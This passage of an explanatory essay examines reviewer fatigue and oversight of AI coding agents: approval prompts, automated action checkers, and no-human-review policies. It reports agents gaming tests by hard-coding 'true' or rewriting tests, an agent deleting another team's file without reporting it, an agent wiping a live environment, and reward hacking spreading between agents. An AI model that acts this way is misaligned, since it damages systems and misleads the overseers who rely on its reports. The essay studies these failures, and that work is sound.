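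Most of the complaints in the Microsoft survey concern the amount and difficulty of the code under review. Respondents saw larger changes, felt more pressure and had trouble keeping up. The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review, which is one to two hours a day if spread over the working week. Sessions on that schedule would rarely be long enough to expect much of a vigilance decrement. In the breast-screening study, readers worked for about two hours without a clear fall in the cancers they found.

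Habituation also explains these responses poorly. A habituated reviewer should find the work easier and check less without noticing, but these reviewers found it more draining and knew they were less thorough than they wanted to be. 56% also said they now put more effort into verifying that a change solves the right problem, while 15% disagreed.

Long sessions could still contribute. A developer may start her one hour of review after five hours of directing agents. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that about a third of daily AI users spend four or more hours a day with AI tools. (Stack Overflow sells data and software to companies that use AI.) In the Microsoft survey, 34% of respondents said they coped by setting aside more time for review, so some reviewing days have probably become longer.

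The survey was also better suited to finding overload than fatigue from long sessions. Many of its questions were about the size, number and quality of changes, but none of the reported questions were about sleep, breaks, time of day or session length. The researchers did ask how many hours people spent reviewing each week. They could use those answers to check whether people who review for 15 hours feel more drained than those who review for five, and whether any difference remains among people who find it equally hard to keep up.

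Other changes may have made review more draining. Sixty-two per cent of respondents said reviewing felt less like a chance to mentor the author, and 19% disagreed. One interviewee described himself as "just a pass through" between agents. Work can become tiring because it has lost its purpose, and shorter sessions or smaller code changes would not solve that.

### Defects that reviewers can't report

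Reviewers can report only defects they noticed, so the 40% who said they more often came across subtly wrong code must have discovered the problem at some point. If reviewers became worse at finding such defects, fewer would give this answer, and the survey would seem to show an improvement.

The answers about thoroughness are probably more useful. In the gym software experiment, such ratings were informative as long as one compared each person only with herself, and the Microsoft respondents also compared themselves with their earlier selves. But participants in the experiment rated themselves immediately after each task, while the Microsoft respondents had to remember how they worked before AI-assisted coding, possibly several years earlier. Their standards may also have risen as they became more suspicious of the code.

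Microsoft probably has the records needed for a better test, since its systems store every review and many later repairs. But the survey was anonymous, so the researchers couldn't match answers to the changes each reviewer had approved. In a new study, they could ask volunteers for permission to do this and send them a single question after some reviews, such as how drained they felt. They could then check whether changes approved when reviewers felt most drained needed more repairs than other changes of the same size by the same authors.

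## Working rules meant to protect the reviewer's attention

None of the measures that Microsoft's reviewers rated involved rest. Developers, engineering teams and AI companies have proposed or adopted some rules that involve rest and others that reduce the number of decisions a person has to make. The table shows which cause of weak review each rule mainly addresses and what kind of support it has.

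| Rule | Main cause it addresses | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Daily and hourly limits | Time on task, sleep loss | Opinion, plus trials with doctors |
| Quiet hours | Sleep loss | One team's account |
| Fewer approval prompts | Habituation | A company's experiment and usage records |
| Smaller changes | Overload | Field records |
| Merging night work in the morning | Sleep loss | Indirect field records |
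| Rotating reviewers | Habituation, time on task | Opinion |
| Second readers | Lapses of any kind | Indirect, from a small experiment |
| Senior sign-off | Inexperience | A company's response to outages |
| Planted defects | Habituation | Practice at airports |
| Reminders to sleep | Sleep loss | Users' reports |
| No human review | All four | Companies' accounts, tests of AI models |

### Limits on hours and sittings

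Yegge recommends programming with agents for no more than four or five hours a day, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly, because keeping up with them is a strain even when it is fun. He reported spending 12 hours with AI on a recent workday himself. His advice comes from experience, apparently not from an experiment. The O'Reilly article also remarks, half seriously, that most developers spend at most a fifth of their time writing code. They would then spend only about an hour and a half a day with agents, so the limit would rarely affect them.

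A daily cap should reduce time on task, but it reduces sleep loss only if people stop earlier in the evening. Someone who directs agents from 10 p.m. to 2 a.m. loses sleep while staying within a four-hour cap. The evidence for limiting a single sitting to one hour is weaker than the rule's popularity suggests. Airport officers who took a break every 20 minutes did no better than those who worked without breaks.

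Both limits also reduce how much code a person can read. Suppose a reviewer reads for three one-hour sittings a day at 300 lines an hour, the slow end of the range that SmartBear recommended after its Cisco study. She reads 900 lines a day. Ten agent changes of 400 lines each would take her

(10 × 400) ÷ (3 × 300) ≈ 4.4 days

or about four and a half working days. At 500 lines an hour she would need 2.7 days, and at Fagan's 125 nearly 11.

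If ten such changes arrived every day, she would fall 3,100 lines further behind each day. After a five-day week, she would need 17 more days to read the backlog. In practice she would probably start to read faster, work past the limit or approve changes unread. A team that limits reading time therefore also has to limit how much code arrives, in this case to about two changes per reviewer per day.

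### What happened when doctors worked shorter shifts

Randomised trials with doctors are a better test of whether such limits improve results. Since 2003, American residents, who are doctors in specialist training, have had a limit of 80 hours a week, averaged over four weeks. The 2003 rules also limited shifts to 24 hours, plus four for handing over patients, according to *Development of the individualised Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety*, the protocol of the iCOMPARE trial.

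An earlier trial, FIRST, covered 138,691 patients and 117 surgical training programs between July 2014 and June 2015 (Northwestern University, 2016). Half the programs followed all the rules in force. In the other half, the flexible programs, residents could work more than 28 hours at a stretch if they needed to. Both groups kept the 80-hour week, so the trial tested limits on shifts rather than on total hours. Patients in the flexible programs were no more likely to die or have serious complications within 30 days. iCOMPARE made a similar comparison in 63 internal medicine programs, with deaths within 30 days as its main measure.

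*The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency* combines 25 studies of deaths within 30 days. A figure below 1 in the table means fewer deaths with shorter shifts.

| Studies | Relative odds or risk of death | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical specialties | 0.89 | 0.85–0.94 |
| Non-surgical specialties | 0.89 | 0.82–0.97 |
| Non-surgical, without studies longer than five years | 1.00 | 0.96–1.05 |
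| Two randomised trials | 1.02 | 1.00–1.05 |
| Shifts cut to 16 hours or less | 0.84 | 0.79–0.89 |

The benefit in non-surgical specialties disappears when the longest studies are excluded. A study that compares patients before and after a new rule also includes the effect of every other improvement in medicine over those years, which probably explains much of the apparent gain. The two randomised trials, presumably FIRST and iCOMPARE, almost rule out a benefit. The figure for shifts of 16 hours or less is more encouraging, but it probably depends mainly on non-randomised studies.

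Counting deaths can miss a tired doctor's mistakes, however, because other hospital staff may catch them. A trial that Landrigan and colleagues published in 2004 counted medical errors instead. *The effects of resident work hours on well‐being, performance, and education* reports that interns in intensive care worked either 30-hour or 16-hour shifts, and that those on the shorter shifts made fewer errors. They also worked about 63 hours a week, compared with 77 to 81 for the others, so we can't tell from the trial whether the shorter shifts or the shorter week reduced errors.

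Rules may also fail to change how much people work or sleep. The same review mentions a group of American pediatric residents whose sleep and working hours did not change significantly after new restrictions. *Pediatric resident's perception of night float system compared to 24 hours system* reports that an internal medicine trial by Desai and colleagues did not measure how long residents with flexible hours worked. If they rarely used that flexibility, the two groups would have differed little.

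For programmers, these results support Yegge's kind of limit more than the one-hour rule, because the clearest drop in errors came when total hours fell too. The comparison is loose, since a "short" shift in Landrigan's trial was as long as the day Karpathy says he spends directing agents, and no trial here compared five hours of work with eight. Shorter shifts also mean more handovers to a doctor who doesn't know the patient. Software teams have a similar problem when a rested colleague takes over the review of code she has never seen.

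### Fewer and better-chosen approval prompts

Boonstra (2026), in *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, describes a team in Google Cloud's technology office whose developers began to click "Approve" reflexively. They stopped checking the agent's work so they could keep up with a constant stream of small requests, such as permission to improve one line. The team introduced quiet hours, so approval requests no longer reach people in the evening or at weekends.

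Quiet hours may help people sleep and recover. They do less to prevent reflexive approvals, which can happen just as easily during working hours. Requests also pile up for Monday unless the agents stop working too. Boonstra gives no counts of approvals or mistakes from before and after the change, so we know that a team found the rule worth having, but not whether it improved review.

The usage records from Claude Code are much larger. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of approval prompts, and by August 2026 the figure was 97%, so refusals had fallen from 7% to 3%. As with pull requests, either better agents or less careful users could explain the change.

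*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that more experienced users let the agent run without approvals more often, but also interrupted it more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with 750 sessions. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for experienced users.

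Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy, in which new users check each step beforehand and experienced users watch and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but an interruption doesn't always mean the user was watching carefully. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came from users who already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. People who had stopped reading the code could still interrupt for several of these reasons. The figures also compare users with different amounts of experience, and those who reach 750 sessions may have been bolder from the start.

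Users who are tired of permission prompts often remove them in a risky way. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, about 5% of active command-line users had told Claude Code to allow any shell command. Another 43% had a rule that was nearly as broad, such as allowing anything written in Python. Asking for approval of every action may therefore lead users to turn off the prompts altogether.

The automated checker that Anthropic made the default in August is meant to prompt the reviewer only when it matters. A quick filter checks each potentially damaging action and errs on the side of blocking. A slower step then rechecks whatever the filter blocked. In an early test, the whole system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Those rates give a d′ of about 3.6, but 52 is a small sample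 and the two rates come from different sets of actions.

This could help with habituation. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous. If the user has to approve every action, only one prompt in 1,000 matters. If the checker has the error rates from that test and the user sees only the actions it blocks, she gets about 48 prompts, 8 of them for dangerous actions. She has much more reason to read the prompts when one in six should be refused, but about two dangerous actions go ahead without anyone seeing them.

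Claude Code sends even fewer requests to the user, because the agent usually looks for a safer approach first. The user takes over approvals after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, reports that its similar mode interrupts the user in only about 7% of conversations.

In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, the checker blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, while testers refused 143. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 that the checker missed, so keeping the human prompts as well would have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers had clicked through many harmless prompts, though, and might have done better if they had seen only a few suspicious ones. Nobody tried that, so the results don't show how well people respond to well-chosen prompts.

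Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of those with manual approval, the agent did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the checker. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Anthropic, which sells the product, still recommends that people review actions themselves when a change to live infrastructure could do great damage.

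Fewer prompts also lead to more code to review. According to Anthropic, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default, and business customers who adopted the checker complete about 25% more pull requests. If their reviewers could only just keep up before, they would leave a fifth of the new total unread. A rule that reduces habituation during the session can therefore increase reviewers' overload when they get to the pull requests.

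### Smaller changes and fewer night merges

Keeping changes small is the usual remedy for overload. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) cites data from the analytics firm Faros AI showing that agents' pull requests are 51% larger on average, but notes that the firm sells into this market. The evidence for small changes comes from field data, mainly the finding at Cisco that reviewers caught fewer defects per line in larger changes.

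Splitting code into smaller changes doesn't reduce the amount to read, since ten changes of 400 lines and forty of 100 lines both come to 4,000 lines. Small changes do give the reviewer more places to stop. They also leave fewer files at the bottom of a long list, where readers in one experiment missed more defects. But one small change can hold up another. When Boonstra's team tried to split an enormous pull request, the first part depended on the second, the second on the third, and the third was waiting for a reviewer in another time zone. By the end of the week the main code was broken and nobody could test all the parts together.

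Osmani also suggests reading according to risk. A small change to a settings file gets an automatic check and a glance, while a change to payments gets tests, two different AI reviewers, a security check and a person who knows that system. If a fifth of those 4,000 lines affected payments, logins or stored data, the reviewer could read that fifth carefully in a day. He has agents sort incoming pull requests and spends a few minutes confirming the ones they label safe. This saves attention, but a dangerous change mislabeled as safe will get only those few minutes.

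Data from Faros AI also give some reason to doubt that good habits are enough. The company tracked 22,000 developers as their teams began using AI more heavily. Merges without any review rose by 31.3%, and teams with disciplined engineering practices were affected as much as the others, according to Osmani.

A rule against merging at night would address both sleep loss and the impatience of someone who wants to finish before bed. The best evidence comes from the Linux kernel, where commits made after midnight were buggier than those made in the morning. If waiting until morning brought night work down to the morning rate, it would prevent about 7 buggy commits per 100 night commits. Some of the difference probably comes from who works at night and on what, so the real gain could be smaller. But a second look in the morning might also catch bugs unrelated to the hour.

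The delay helps most if somebody else does the morning review. A developer who writes code at two in the morning and merges it at nine has slept for perhaps five hours, and if she does this all week, her attention will keep getting worse. It is simpler to let the agent work overnight without supervision. Anthropic reports that Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, runs research agents overnight that return finished pull requests for people to review in the morning. Nobody has to stay up, although the morning queue may be long.

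Boonstra's team introduced one rule that works in the opposite direction, letting reviewers approve a pull request on condition that it later passes its tests. This avoids 12-hour delays between time zones, and the reviewer can go to bed instead of waiting for results. But the tests won't reveal a silent defect, so catching one depends on how well the reviewer read the code before approving it.

### Rotation, second readers and senior sign-off

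Rotating reviewers should reduce both habituation to one agent and time on task, since each person reviews fewer of that agent's changes in a row, but the case for it still rests mostly on argument, not evidence. In breast screening, having the second reader work in reverse order made no detectable difference to the cancers found, so changing when each reviewer is fresh doesn't guarantee better results. Rotation also gives code to people who know it less well. It makes sense to rotate among reviewers who already know that part of the program, but few small teams can do that.

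A second reader offers some protection whatever caused the first to miss something. Participants in the gym software experiment resolved 39% of the silent defects. As a rough estimate, if two people had worked separately on each task, with the same success rates for each defect, at least one would have succeeded about 59% of the time. For the hardest defect, which only one participant in twelve resolved, the figure would be just 16%, because the second person would probably also fail to think of the awkward case.

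The estimate also depends on the second reviewer working as hard as the first. She may work less carefully if she can see that a colleague has approved the change, or if she assumes that someone else will read what she skips. Hiding the first verdict until she has given her own would remove part of this problem with little effort.

AI reviewers can serve as additional readers. Osmani describes an engineer who ran four of them on 146 pull requests over three and a half weeks. They flagged 617 different places in the code, and 93.4% of these were each flagged by only one of the four. Osmani concludes that teams should combine tools that work differently.

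Such low agreement may also mean that the tools missed many defects. Suppose two reviewers each find 20 real defects, and only two are the same. If every defect was equally easy to find and the reviewers worked independently, the code would contain about 20 × 20 ÷ 2 = 200 defects, and neither reviewer would have found most of them. The true number would be lower if each tool specialised in a different kind of defect. Many of the 617 flags may also have been false alarms, which would overlap just as little.

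In March 2026, after a series of outages on Amazon's shopping site, a senior vice-president told staff that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (Orosz, 2026) quotes the order from a Financial Times report. A briefing note had listed AI-assisted changes among the factors in the outages.

The rule mainly addresses inexperience, and there is some evidence that inexperience matters. In the gym software experiment, advanced programmers resolved far more silent defects than beginners did, though both groups were small. But sign-off adds work for the people who are probably already the busiest. If five junior engineers each submit two 400-line changes a day, one senior engineer has the same 4,000 lines to read, which will take her four and a half days. She could instead sign off in seconds without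 reviewing the code.

Sign-off also wouldn't prevent every failure. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud division let its Kiro agent make changes to a system that customers used. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption, according to the same reporting. A senior engineer reviewing code would not have been in a position to stop that, but tighter permissions or a well-timed approval prompt might have.

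### Planted defects and reminders to sleep

Software teams could plant known defects among real changes, as airports insert images of weapons into baggage scans. This should counter habituation, because reviewers would see defects more often and find out quickly when they had missed one. Teams could also count the misses, which pull-request records don't include.

Planting defects could greatly lower the reviewer's threshold for objecting. With 1 defective change in 100, she should object only when a change looks at least 99 times as typical of defective code as of sound code. Adding five planted defects to those 100 changes lowers the ratio to about 17. She should then catch more real defects, but she'll also object to more sound code, and her colleagues will have to deal with those objections.

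Measuring fatigue this way is slow. To detect a fall in the hit rate from 70% to 50% with reasonable confidence, a team needs to plant about 90 defects early in people's sessions and 90 late. At one defect per person per day, ten reviewers would need 18 working days and a single reviewer about nine months.

The team must also ensure that a planted defect never reaches users, even if a reviewer approves it. Anthropic's experiment shows a safe way to do this for approval prompts: it changed only the text that testers saw, so no dangerous command ever ran. For pull requests, a program could block the merge and immediately tell the reviewer what she missed.

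Claude already provides an unplanned safeguard against sleep loss by telling some users to go to bed. Hundreds of people have reported this advice, which Claude sometimes gives several times in one conversation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session*). Claude often gets the time wrong, and one user got the advice at 8:30 in the morning. Sam McAllister, who works at Anthropic, called the habit a "bit of a character tic" that the company hoped to fix. Outside experts suggested that it might come from phrases in the training data, hidden instructions, or how the model handles very long conversations.

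Some users found the messages thoughtful, but these reports contain no evidence that anyone went to bed earlier or reviewed code better. Users who get several false alarms, such as a reminder at breakfast, will probably ignore the one that comes at three in the morning. An ordinary clock would be more useful than these reminders. Steinberger's status line at least shows correctly how long his session has lasted, though he still has to act on it.

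### Software that no human reviews

StrongDM, which makes security software, has gone furthest in relying less on people. Under its AI team's rules, described in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), people must not write code and "code must not be reviewed by humans". The company believes that since late 2024 agents have been good enough that their work becomes more correct over a long run, whereas earlier models piled up errors until the program collapsed.

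The team soon found that tests alone couldn't replace a reader. An agent could pass a narrow test by having the program always return "true", or rewrite the test to match faulty code. So the team wrote scenarios, descriptions of what a user does from start to finish, and often stored them where the coding agent couldn't see them. An AI model estimates the share of all attempts in which the software would probably have satisfied the user. The team also built working imitations of services such as Slack and Google Docs to run thousands of scenarios an hour, including failures too dangerous to try on the real services.

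Willison visited the three-person team in October 2025. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (2026), he compares the hidden scenarios to testing by an aggressive outside team, which is expensive but works well. He was surprised to see the approach used for software that manages people's access permissions, and he balked at the price. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI use, which Willison puts at $20,000 a month.

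Others object on grounds of responsibility. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's approach inverts how we assign responsibility for what software does, and that existing regulation isn't ready for it. Osmani makes the similar but more practical point that nobody can phone a model at three in the morning and hold it to account. He adds that when one AI writes the code, another reviews it and a third judges the result, all three may share blind spots, and they rarely notice a requirement that nobody wrote down.

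Osmani doesn't want people to read every line either, and thinks the volume of code has made that impossible. He considers it reasonable for someone working alone on a program with no users to let AI review almost everything. On a large system that many people depend on, he would still have a person review the parts where a mistake would hurt someone. Calculations based on reading speed support his claim about volume, but they don't determine which changes a person should still read.

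Reviewer fatigue is a good argument for StrongDM's side. An automated check doesn't get tired, and Anthropic's checker, unlike the testers, blocked the same share of dangerous commands however long the session had lasted. Even a mediocre check may be better than a good reviewer in her sixth hour if its accuracy never drops. But the argument holds only if the agents being checked do the task rather than merely pass the check.

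### How often agents cheat

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching the goal in a way that undermines its purpose, and crossing a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

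The table includes figures from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The last column gives the chance of at least one cheat in ten tasks, if the test rates applied to everyday work and the tasks were independent of each other.

| Model | Runs with cheating | At least one cheat in ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8% |
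| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 87% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | More than 99.9% |

With the best model, a team with ten changes a day would encounter cheating about once every two and a half working weeks. With the worst, most of each day's changes would involve cheating. A rule against human review that is defensible with one agent could therefore be reckless with another, so a team that switches to a cheaper model should reconsider the rule. Everyday rates may be lower if Gray Swan's scenarios encourage cheating more than ordinary work does.

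Instructions, as well as the choice of model, affect how often agents cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. This supports StrongDM's decision to hide its scenarios.

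Agents in Vaid's study could see their teammates' earlier work, and 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat then cheated themselves. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did. An AI reviewer that stops one bad change may therefore leave an example for the next agent to copy, unless the team also removes the rejected work from the shared record. Human reviewers might have the same problem if they leave rejected changes where agents can read them.

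An agent that rarely cheats can still produce many defects, because it can make honest mistakes. The billing code that ignored refunds in the gym software experiment passed the checks without any cheating. A hidden scenario would have caught the mistake if someone had thought to include a refund. People at a company like StrongDM no longer read the code, but they still have to decide what the software should do and imagine how it could go wrong. Most participants in the experiment failed at that step, although they were not tired.
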